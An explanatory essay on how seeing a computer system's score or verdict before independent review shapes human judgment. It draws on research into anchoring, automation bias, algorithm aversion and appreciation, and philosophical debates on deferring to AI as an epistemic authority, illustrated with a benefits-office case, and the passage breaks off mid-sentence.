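# How a machine's answer can steer human judgment before independent review

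## What happens when the machine's answer comes first

Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use computer systems that produce a score, label, recommendation, estimate or text about a case, and they ask a person to check it before anyone acts. The term *machine's answer* covers any such output. The check is most useful when the person has formed their own view of the case, but often they see the answer before they have read it. Psychologists have studied how seeing an answer early affects judgment since the 1970s, first with arbitrary numbers and later with automated aids in simulated cockpits.

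In an invented case, an official in a benefits office opens a claimant's file that a computer system has already marked "high risk", on a scale of low, medium and high. The official must confirm the mark or change it. The file lists two missed appointments and a recent change of address, and contains an orderly set of payslips. Without the mark, the official would have rated this claimant low risk.

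The official may adopt the mark after reading little or none of the file. Or they may read the file, find it fairly harmless, and settle on medium, between their own view and the system's. The mark can also change how the official reads the file. The missed appointments start to look like evasion and the change of address like concealment, while the official only glances at the payslips. The official may then confirm "high" in good faith and write a page of reasons, all taken from the file.

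The office's records show very little of this. A confirmed mark looks the same whether the official never opened the file, read it with the mark in mind, or would have written "high" anyway. The office cannot tell agreement from influence in a single case unless the official made an independent judgment, meaning one formed and recorded before seeing the machine's answer.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the shift of a judgment towards a value or verdict that the person has already seen. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave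 their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that started from 10 and 45 per cent in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Later work supports the general finding, though not every part of it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, found an average effect of about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large by the usual conventions and remains so after correction for publication bias. The effect was weaker, or absent, when the anchor was a random number. The famous wheel is therefore among the weakest kinds of anchor, and a mark from a plausible source may well have more influence. *Anchoring effect*, a chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that sentencing demands influenced even trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience.

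The cause is less settled. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. In one experiment they used to support this, the anchor came from people's own unfinished work. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there, but not far enough.

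People may stop adjusting early partly because they dislike large moves. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found in seven studies with 5,279 participants that people were less likely to adjust by more than a given amount when that amount was closer to the maximum the task allowed. On the benefits office's form, changing "high" to "low" is the largest move possible, so the official who believes "low" might still write "medium".

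If the machine's answer sways an official only because the official adjusts too little from it, the system's competence changes only the starting point. A good system starts the official near the truth on most files, so adjusting too little causes only a small error. The error is larger on files where the system is badly wrong, because those need the most adjustment.

In its simple form, the account implies that people adjust step by step and so end up nearer the anchor when they have less time. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants, published in December 2025 in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. They would discard the current version of the model, but they still regard adjustment models as the most promising line for future work.

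Strack and Mussweiler offered a different explanation, selective accessibility, in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* (1997). To decide whether a quantity is above or below 65, a person considers the possibility that it is 65 and recalls things that would fit. Those things then come to mind most easily when the person makes the estimate. Our official does the same when asking "is this claimant high risk?" and looking for signs that the answer is yes. A mark from a competent system is a more believable hypothesis than a number from a wheel, so on this account the official should test it more seriously and find more reasons in its favour. A later warning that the system is unreliable would then do little good, because the official has already read the file with the mark in mind.

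The third explanation is that people treat the anchor as information, because they assume that whoever mentions a number had a reason to choose it. *Comparing Is Believing* (1999), also by Mussweiler and Strack, lists this among existing accounts as "conversational inference" but finds it insufficient. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) gives the example of someone asked whether Elvis was older or younger than 75 when he died, who may suppose that 75 was not picked at random. People have no reason to suppose this when they watch a wheel pick the number. Of the explanations, this one makes the most specific prediction about the source. The shift should grow with the system's apparent competence, shrink when the official learns that the system is often wrong, and disappear for a wheel. Under this explanation, following the system may not be a bias at all if its record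 is good.

The evidence does not show which explanation is correct. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found that anchors moved people's estimates less when the anchors carried less information about the answer and when people felt they knew the subject. Its results fit adjustment better than selective accessibility. They also fit a "noise" account, in which the same bias moves an estimate further when the person's knowledge leaves a wide range of plausible values.

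Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, argue from eye movements that both processes occur. Their participants, students in Beijing, spent roughly a fifth less time looking at the relevant material when they had an anchor, and their eyes moved across it faster. Eye movements are only indirect evidence of what people were thinking, and the samples were small (97 and 31 people). The anchor made no significant difference to the students' estimates for toilet paper, probably because they knew what it cost.

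The explanations differ most on whether a warning would help officials at the benefits office. If an official treats the mark as information, being told honestly how often the system is wrong should reduce the mark's influence. If the mark has already shaped how the official read the file, the official would have to read it again, and would have trouble doing so without being influenced by the mark.

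### Automation bias

Automation bias, unlike anchoring, requires an automated aid. It means following the aid when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the aid did not detect it. The idea comes from work on cockpit automation in the 1990s by Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka called the first kind of mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Errors of commission include following an automated directive without checking it and following it despite contrary information.

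One of her experiments shows both. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that prompted them when a response was due. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always correct.

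The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. A student who did not press the button when the aircraft passed a marked point on one of these events made an error of omission. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, while students who had worked without an aid missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. A student who responded to a gauge alarm when the gauge showed a normal reading made an error of commission. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives.

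The aid still raised overall performance, to about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with about 84 without it. The students underestimated its reliability, putting it at a little over 80 per cent when it was 94, yet they followed most of its wrong directives. They were also busy with a joystick throughout, unlike an official reading a file, so the size of these effects may not carry over to desk work.

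Anchoring and automation bias are easy to run together, and the difference lies in what each one counts. Anchoring is a movement of judgment. It can happen whether the anchor is right or wrong, and whether it comes from a computer, a prosecutor or a wheel. Automation bias is a mistake, so a correct answer cannot produce it, and it can arise when the aid displays nothing. An official who moves from low to medium under a wrong "high" mark has shifted towards the anchor without obeying the system. An official who passes an unmarked file with forged payslips in it has made an error of omission, with no verdict on the screen to move towards. (If the official reads the absence of a mark as a verdict of "low", the case is harder to classify.)

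The two overlap when a wrong mark leads the official to confirm it. Either anchoring or plain deference may have caused this error of commission. Collins raises the difficulty of telling them apart in a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people used a model's prediction to judge whether students would pass or fail a class. Because there were only two possible answers, adjustment was visible only when people disagreed with the model. The results therefore do not show whether people adjusted from an anchor or deferred to the model unless they saw a clear reason not to.

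People's accounts of how they reached a decision can also be unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. When the pilots described their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there. If officials do the same, a written statement of reasons is weak evidence of what they found in the file for themselves.

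### Two orders of work

An office can choose when a person sees the machine's answer. In the answer-first order, the person sees it before or while judging the case. In the judge-first order, the person records a judgment, then sees the answer and may revise the judgment. The benefits official works answer-first because the mark was already on the file when it arrived.

Most research on advice has people make their own estimate before they see the advice, in a design called the judge-advisor system. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes a participant in the role of "judge" who makes an estimate, receives advice, and then makes a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. The distance between the two estimates shows how far the advice moved that person, and researchers express it as the weight of advice. When the advice comes first,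 there is no initial estimate to compare with, so researchers have to infer its influence from other people who saw different advice or none.

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared seeing advice before guessing with guessing first, in five studies, and found that seeing advice first can push people away from it as well as draw them towards it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the studies, in which participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph. When the advice was sensible (the median guess of a separate group), people who saw it first tended to push away from it, and fewer of them ended up close to it than of those who had guessed first. When the advice was extreme, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40, it pulled the advice-first group towards it. The people who guessed first were more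 accurate, but both orders led to more accurate guesses than having no advice. The participants believed that the advice came from another survey taker, and people might not show the same resistance to a system with a reputation for accuracy.

Another argument for the judge-first order is that two opinions are better than one mainly because their errors differ and partly cancel. Suppose the right score for a claimant is 50 out of 100. The system gives 80, and the official, working alone, would have given 30. The average is 55, close to the right score. If the official sees the 80 first and settles on 65, the average is 72.5, yet the two scores look reassuringly close. Tversky and Kahneman described how people have more confidence in predictions from inputs that agree, although inputs that repeat one another agree easily and add little accuracy.

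Adding people does not restore independence if they all see the same answer. Skitka compared 48 students working alone at the flight simulator with 48 pairs, all of whom had the aid, and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The second member of each pair had multiplication problems to solve but was also told to monitor the instruments.

People also anchor each other without any machine, as when an official asks a colleague, "I make this one high, what do you think?" *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found that people who ask this way gain less from averaging the opinions, because the anchor introduces shared error. The judge-first order can make officials more likely to ask this way. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), by the same three researchers, argues that thinking a question through before seeking advice brings people's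 own views to mind and so makes them more likely to reveal those views when they ask. An official who has recorded a judgment is therefore better off keeping it from the colleague until the colleague has recorded one too.

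## Why people credit a machine's answer with authority

Officials who believe the system is a better judge of claimants than they are have a reason to follow its mark. That reason is good if the system's record supports the belief, but officials seldom see the record. *Apparent superiority* is the belief that a machine's answer is better than one's own judgment, whether or not the machine's record supports it. People base this belief largely on what they can see of the answer and what they assume about the system that produced it.

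*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on user trust, points out that users can't observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. Another review, *Trust in AI* (2024), gives four conditions for an accurate inference: the cue must be relevant to how well the system performs, and the user must have access to it, notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, an official at a benefits office sees the screen's layout, which has no bearing on accuracy, but never sees the relevant error rate in the procurement file.

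### What the cues show about accuracy

Suppose the official's screen now shows a score of 87.3 out of 100 as well as the words "high risk", with a paragraph of reasons below and the ministry's crest above.

A score's decimal place shows how finely the system reports its scores, not how accurate they are. A system whose scores are typically 20 points out can still print 87.3, while a better one might round to 90. Exact figures are easier than vague answers to check later against what happened. It is less clear that they impress people. *Missing Pieces* (2024) tested several designs of a tool that estimated earnings for gig drivers. The researchers expected finer-grained estimates to increase trust and reliance, and ranges to reduce them. The results only partly supported each expectation, and trust did not differ significantly between the designs.

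Consistency is better evidence, up to a point. A system that gives the same file the same score on Monday and Friday avoids the random variation found in officials' judgments. But it may still be wrong in the same way every time. If it always treats a change of address as a sign of fraud, it will misjudge every honest claimant who has moved. People who check a consistent machine can also adopt its errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who worked from machine suggestions made more systematic errors, while people who worked without them made more random ones. A machine may influence people even when it is inconsistent. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites work in which inconsistent AI advice affected people's moral judgments.

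An official deciding a claim may think a computer's answer is neutral because the computer has no grudge against the claimant. But a system without motives can still treat some people worse than others. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), researchers gave language models identical scientific papers to referee and added one sentence about where each paper came from. Scores rose by an average of 0.25 points when the sentence named a "world-leading lab" and fell by an average of 0.72 points when it named a "lesser-known institution". Scores fell for 88 per cent of the papers with the less prestigious description. The experiment did not measure how neutral people believe machines to be.

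A colleague who writes a clear paragraph about a file has probably read the file and thought about it, but a language model can write an equally clear paragraph in support of a wrong mark. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a chatbot's wording was and how closely its replies fitted the user's situation. Participants chose to approve or reject, talked to the chatbot, and chose again. With every version, between 38 and 44 per cent switched from approval to rejection. After the researchers controlled for first choices, trust in the chatbot's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted reliance. All the versions were presumably fluent, so the experiment did not test whether a clumsy chatbot would have persuaded fewer people.

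*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) suggests that hidden workings may reduce a system's mystique rather than add to it. Online participants rated how well they understood the way a judge, or an algorithm, assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings averaged 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Among other participants, who had to explain the process in detail before answering, the ratings averaged 3.22 and 3.03. Having to explain also narrowed the gap between humans and algorithms for recruiters and radiologists, although people still claimed to understand recruiters better than the algorithm (3.74 compared with 2.94).

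Bonezzi and his co-authors argue that people project their own way of thinking onto other people more than onto algorithms, and so mistake familiarity with their own reasoning for knowledge of a human judge's reasoning. In a further experiment, this illusion increased trust in human decisions relative to algorithmic ones. Hidden workings therefore seem to reduce a machine's authority somewhat. They also leave the official with one less way to find a mistake, although they are not evidence that the machine is inaccurate.

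An official who sees the ministry's crest on a system knows that an institution has adopted it, and may assume that somebody tested it first. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) classes such adoption as an extrinsic cue, meaning one that comes from social, organisational or industrial processes outside the development of the model. According to the paper, these cues are acceptable when they provide supporting evidence about the system's ability, the intentions behind it or the integrity of its process. Adoption is good evidence if the ministry tried the system on old files and compared its marks with the outcomes, but not if the ministry bought it only to clear a backlog. Users may not ask which of these happened. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Milella and Cabitza, 2026) cites a study of users in India by Kapania and colleagues, who found that people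 often gave AI systems authority for reasons unrelated to the systems' reliability.

### A machine's verdict and a journal's name

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making*, a preprint posted in January 2026, tested an institutional cue and a machine's verdict in the same task. The task comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers collect the studies on a question and first screen out irrelevant ones by reading only titles and abstracts. Participants read abstracts and decided which studies to include.

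The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see abstracts that an AI had recommended, abstracts that an AI had disapproved of, or abstracts with no AI input. Every participant saw some abstracts labeled with a prestigious journal, some with a less prestigious one, and some with no journal information. The 977 participants were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees, and Western professionals. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

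The AI's appraisals biased decisions in all three groups, an effect the preprint describes as "strong and consistent". Journal prestige had a limited influence, mainly making people more likely to include an irrelevant abstract when it carried a prestigious journal's label.

The small effect of prestige fits earlier work on human reviewers. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found only weak evidence that the status of a country or institution biased scientists who rated abstracts. It also describes an experiment in which 347 English clinicians rated an abstract only slightly higher when it appeared to come from a high-income country instead of a low-income one.

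But the comparison between the two cues is uneven. The AI's appraisal answered the question participants had to answer, whether to include the abstract, while the journal's name was only background. A colleague's "include" or "exclude" might have swayed them just as much. No condition had a human adviser, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of a machine's authority from ordinary anchoring on a verdict.

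People may defer to an AI's answer for reasons other than its label. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues showed people the same information under different labels, and people trusted it more when it was labeled as written by a human. Eye-tracking data indicated that they relied heavily on the label. If that holds for abstract screening, participants in that task followed the AI's appraisals despite the label, perhaps because the AI gave them a definite answer.

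### Who accepts the machine's answer

Milella and Cabitza studied which people are most ready to treat an AI system as an *epistemic authority*, a source so much better placed than they are on a subject that they have reason to defer to it. They call this readiness "algority". Philosophers disagree about when such deference is justified. The researchers surveyed 610 people in Italy, starting with computer science students at the University of Milano-Bicocca and recruiting others through them. More than 60 per cent of the respondents were under 26.

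The survey drew on three existing questionnaires, with five items on trust in automation, nine on belief in its performance (one was "Automated systems have 100% perfect performance"), and six on attitudes to authority in moral matters. Milella and Cabitza added nine questions, asking respondents whether AI makes fewer errors in sensitive fields, whether it should replace human authorities or experts, and whether they would believe its predictions about jobs and dating. They also asked whether respondents would rather have an AI or a person judge them in a criminal case, a job interview or a credit application, and whether they would take a navigation system's route over a friend's.

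People who trusted automation more were slightly more willing to give AI authority. The highest correlation, 0.26, was with willingness to let AI replace experts, and it accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in the answers. When Milella and Cabitza divided respondents into higher-trust and lower-trust groups, the two groups did not differ significantly on replacing experts. Belief in automation's performance gave similar but weaker results. People who attached more importance to authority were slightly less inclined to accept an AI's judgment in a criminal case (correlation −0.11). Milella and Cabitza conclude that the differences are too small to matter much in practice.

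The answers also date from November 2022 to January 2024, when public chatbots were new, and they concern imagined situations. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice from AI, suggests that general attitudes toward AI affect people's responses mainly by shaping how they assess a particular message. The coefficient linking general trust in AI to trust in the advice fell from about 0.20 to about 0.05, and was no longer significant, once the researchers accounted for how people had appraised the message. The link between general trust in AI and people's intention to rely on the advice shrank by a similar amount.

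In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers saw a table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the sentence was correct. The researchers wrote these sentences themselves, so they controlled where the errors appeared.

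The experiment randomly varied three things. The first three of the ten suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. Half could win a £0.75 bonus if they were in the most accurate 10%.

Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus had any clear effect on how people handled the remaining seven. Participants who had the extra work of supplying the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the participants.

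The strongest predictor was people's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey. Participants who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong machine answers (*overreliance*) and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers (*underreliance*). The finding is only a correlation, and the researchers had attitude scores for just 1,230 of the participants.

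The mix of suggestions also favoured the sceptics. Four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong, so rejecting them all would have scored 57 per cent and accepting them all 43 per cent. If the system had been right 95 per cent of the time, rejecting every suggestion would have scored 5 per cent and accepting every one 95 per cent. The sceptics' advantage in this experiment therefore doesn't justify staffing every review with sceptics.

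People caught a much larger share of the errors they were able to check. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of those in which the figure came from the wrong place in the table, but 31 per cent of those they could see only if they understood the reporting rules.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to disagree about whether people favour a machine's answer. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would rely on a statistical model for forecasts such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts alongside the true results. All participants then chose whether to stake their bonus on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to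 choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

Logg, Minson and Moore used the judge-advisor design in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph, and all received the same numerical advice. Some believed the advice came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from people. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved their estimates further towards it.

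People may start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they watch one fail, which would help reconcile the results. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants were readier to choose the model if they had not seen its mistakes. The tasks also differed, since Logg's participants could move part of the way towards the algorithm's advice, while Dietvorst's had to choose one forecaster outright.

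Later studies put more emphasis on the type of task. The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Its co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and that the decision does not need to be personal. They tend to prefer it for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. A benefits claim may or may not meet the second condition, since an official could see it as a calculation of risk or as a judgment about a particular person's circumstances.

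The coders for this meta-analysis rated how capable people perceive AI to be in each context. The analysis therefore explains preferences by AI's apparent superiority, and people can prefer AI on a task it does badly. Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covers 440 effects from 76,142 people and finds that consumers are slightly averse to AI on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The reaction varied with the domain and with what researchers called the technology. Zehnle and her co-authors suspect that consumer resistance often results from how researchers study it.

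The evidence is mixed on whether seeing a system make errors reduces people's reliance on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on a system when they had read that it was more accurate or had watched it perform better. Yet in *Bias in the Loop*, three wrong suggestions in a row made no difference. One possible reason is that Dietvorst's participants saw the true results, while the people checking emissions tables had to find the errors themselves. Someone who misses an error has no reason to trust the system less. The benefits official is in a similar position, because the office may not learn for months, if ever, that a claimant marked "high risk" was honest.

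Expertise does not reliably protect people from either mistake. Logg and her co-authors found that professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched expert judgment. Experts who accept advice for that reason become more confident but have few of their errors corrected. Knowledge of AI, as distinct from knowledge of the subject, may increase reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people with greater AI literacy followed the chatbot more.

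### Separating cues from the record

An official can roughly separate the cues from the evidence in a few minutes. They first list everything that makes the answer convincing, including things that seem too trivial to write down, and then ask whether each item would still be there if the answer were wrong. For the claimant marked "high risk", the list might look like this.

| What makes the mark convincing | Would it still be there if the mark were wrong? |
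|---|---|
| The score is 87.3, not "about 90" | Yes |
| The system gives the same score when run again | Yes, if the error is systematic |
| The system has nothing against the claimant | Yes |
| The paragraph of reasons is clear | Yes |
| The ministry adopted the system | Yes |
| The claimant missed two appointments | Quite possibly, since honest claimants miss appointments too |
| The employer has no record of the claimant's payslips | Much less likely |

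The last item deserves the most weight, and the official can check it without the system. The missed appointments deserve some weight if people who really are high risk miss appointments more often than others.

Evidence about the system as a whole needs a different question. Suppose the ministry had tested the system on 500 old files and found that 90 per cent of its marks were correct. That result would still be there if this particular mark were wrong, but it is more than a mere cue. The official should instead ask whether the result would be there if the system were *usually* wrong. In that case, the crest and the decimal place would look the same, but a fair test on similar files would have come out differently.

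An office can also test whether its officials' trust depends on the cues or on the system's quality. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* describes a method in which researchers change the quality that a cue should reflect and measure whether people's trust changes with it. The office could use closed files to try this, showing officials marks from a weaker version of the system on the same screen. If the officials had a fair chance to notice the difference but trusted the weaker version just as much, their trust would not depend on the system's accuracy.

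## How much weight the answer deserves

Suppose the ministry tested the system fairly and found that it judges claimants more accurately than the official does. The official still reads the file and may disagree with the system. Philosophers have long debated whether a layperson's view should count for anything against an expert's. Some think the expert's verdict should replace the layperson's own reasons, and others think the layperson should weigh both.

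### Replacing one's own reasons

*Preemption* means letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons instead of weighing it alongside them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority. His test, as Zagzebski explains in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), is roughly whether people would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by trying to act on those reasons themselves. Zagzebski applies a similar test to belief. In her view, someone else's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by adopting it than by working the matter out myself, and I should then let it replace my other reasons.

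*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) traces the "track-record" argument for preemption to Raz and Zagzebski. The argument is that if a source is reliably more accurate than you are, any compromise between its verdicts and your own reasoning risks making you less accurate.

Suppose a system and an official each judge whether 100 files are high risk. The system is right on 90 and the official, working alone, on 70. If they disagree on 30 files, the system must be right on 25 of those and the official on five. An official who can't tell the five from the 25 should follow the system on all 30. But an official who can identify even two of the five, perhaps because those files contain a letter missing from the system's input, would get 92 right by overriding the system only on those two. The system's track record is therefore a strong argument against overriding it on a hunch, but a weaker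 one when the official has a specific reason.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann prefers a different argument, that an expert has normally already considered the layperson's evidence and evaluated it better. A layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict may count it twice or weigh it badly, and will move away from a judgment they themselves consider better. Grundmann compares this to learning that red-looking objects are under a red light, after which their red appearance, however vivid, is no longer evidence of their colour.

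Grundmann limits his argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that they have relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on matters outside the expert's field, or that the same evidence could reasonably support different answers. He thinks these limits seldom matter when a layperson consults a human expert. They matter more at the benefits office, where a system may work only from dates, amounts and addresses, while the official can also read a hospital's letter explaining the missed appointments.

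### Weighing the verdict with one's own reasons

On the total evidence view, a layperson should give an authority's verdict a lot of weight but still count their own other reasons. Lange associates this view with Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, among others. One argument for it concerns plainly absurd advice, such as Zagzebski's example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey argues that if the patient's own reasons no longer count, the patient has no basis for rejecting the prescription.

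Grundmann replies that the patient can still use any reasons that don't depend on medical knowledge. For example, other doctors may disagree, or the advice may contradict itself or conflict with what another science has established. But he does not think a judgment's apparent absurdity shows that it is wrong. A student in a first logic course may be sure an argument is invalid when the instructor correctly says it is valid. The student should believe the instructor even if the argument still looks invalid.

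The two views therefore differ most when a file seems harmless to the official, but not because of anything the system could have missed. On the total evidence view, the official's impression is some evidence against a "high" mark. On Grundmann's view, the official should give that impression no weight if they have good grounds for treating the system as an expert.

Those grounds can be weak. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, requires a substantial gap between authority and layperson, and says that we would not normally treat someone who is right 80 per cent of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. Grundmann accepts in a footnote that weak evidence of expertise only partly displaces the layperson's own reasons. An official who knows only that the ministry bought the system has weak evidence of this kind.

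### Applying the two views to AI

Lange argues that three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. One is that authorities are fallible and can overlook something a layperson knows. When a system has a good record and hidden workings, users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. A preemptionist can answer that Grundmann's limits already exempt evidence the expert lacked, so these users are misapplying preemption. That answer is little help to officials who haven't been told what data the system uses.

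Another objection is that preemption can trap people who have learned to trust the wrong authorities, because they may no longer use their own reasons to question those authorities. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because its errors come without self-doubt or visible lapses in reasoning. That claim is too broad, since some systems do report low confidence. But an official who sees only a "high risk" mark gets no sign of doubt. A preemptionist who requires good evidence of expertise still has to explain how the official would notice that the evidence was out of date.

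Lange's remaining objection is that preemption cuts people off from the basis of their own beliefs. A human expert can usually offer reasons to replace that basis, while an opaque system gives only a verdict. Grundmann replies that laypeople keep their own reasons but must not use them to settle the question. A doctor could then keep studying a scan while accepting the machine's diagnosis. But it is hard to see why a busy doctor would keep doing this. Lange has a similar worry, that experts who always defer will lose the skill to notice a bad answer.

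Lange's own proposal is that users should defer to a system with an established advantage unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- The case lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user holds independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

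Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but it has much in common with Grundmann's limited preemption. Under both views, the official may act on the hospital's letter and should follow the system when nothing on the list applies. Lange's definition requires users to integrate the answer with their own reasons, but his procedure ends with plain deference, so he leaves it unclear how much an official's unexplained doubt should count. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel also defends a restricted version of preemption, in which laypeople may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

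### Whether a layperson can use Lange's conditions

An official without technical training can recognise a case outside the system's domain if someone has described that domain in ordinary terms, but otherwise can only guess. For example, an official who reads that the system was "tested on single adults claiming housing support" can see that a family's claim falls outside its domain.

Evidence of recurring errors is much harder for one official to gather alone. Suppose the official eventually learns the outcome of 20 marked files. A system that is wrong one time in ten would make three or more mistakes in those files about a third of the time. A system that is wrong twice as often would make two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The official could easily mistake either system for the other. The office as a whole could tell them apart because it has thousands of outcomes to compare.

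The official can use a disagreement between authorities only if the second authority is about as reliable as the first and reached its verdict separately. An experienced colleague who hasn't seen the mark might qualify. A second computer system trained on the same old decisions might repeat the first system's mistakes, and its agreement would then add little.

Of the conditions for rejecting the system's answer, officials can best apply the one about evidence the system did not have, because they have the file and need only a list of what the system used. It is also the easiest to abuse, since almost every file contains something the system did not read, and an official who dislikes a mark can nearly always find an excuse to reject it. A preemptionist would say that the official is then relying on their own judgment, which has a worse record than the system's. The condition is safer if the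 official has to name the evidence and explain why it changes the answer. The hospital's letter meets this requirement because it explains the missed appointments, but a neatly written covering note does not.

### Whether a machine can be an authority

The argument so far assumes that a machine can be an authority, which philosophers dispute. Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems can be, and Lange agrees. According to Lange, Hauswald treats authority as being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, so a machine needs no beliefs or intention to communicate. Lange adds that many people find it obvious that AI systems already play this role, which he takes as a reason to reject definitions that require beliefs.

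Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) disagree, arguing in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. They think a person who has properly mastered such a system can form a "hybrid" agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI a weak form of authority in certain contexts.

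The dispute continued in two 2026 papers. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau argues against the claim that an opaque AI system deserves the same blind trust as a human expert because laypeople can't see inside the expert's reasoning either. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert, two categories that people usually keep apart.

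Part of this disagreement is about words. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 master's thesis, points out that concepts such as testimony were made for humans and usually require an intention to communicate, which present systems probably lack. Whether philosophers extend the concept to machines doesn't change how often the machines are wrong. A nurse can judge a fever better by reading a thermometer than by feeling the patient's forehead, even though the thermometer understands nothing about fever.

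Understanding matters more when something goes wrong. The official can ask a human expert whether the hospital's letter changes anything and expect a reply based on the case, but a scoring system with no field for letters can't provide one. Responsibility matters too. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that if large language models can't be held accountable, they can't be epistemic authorities either. Both points are reasons for keeping a person in charge of the decision, but they don't settle how far that person should move towards a score of 80.

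### When following the machine is a bias

People can follow a wrong answer for good reasons. Collins makes this objection to the student pass-or-fail experiments in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022).

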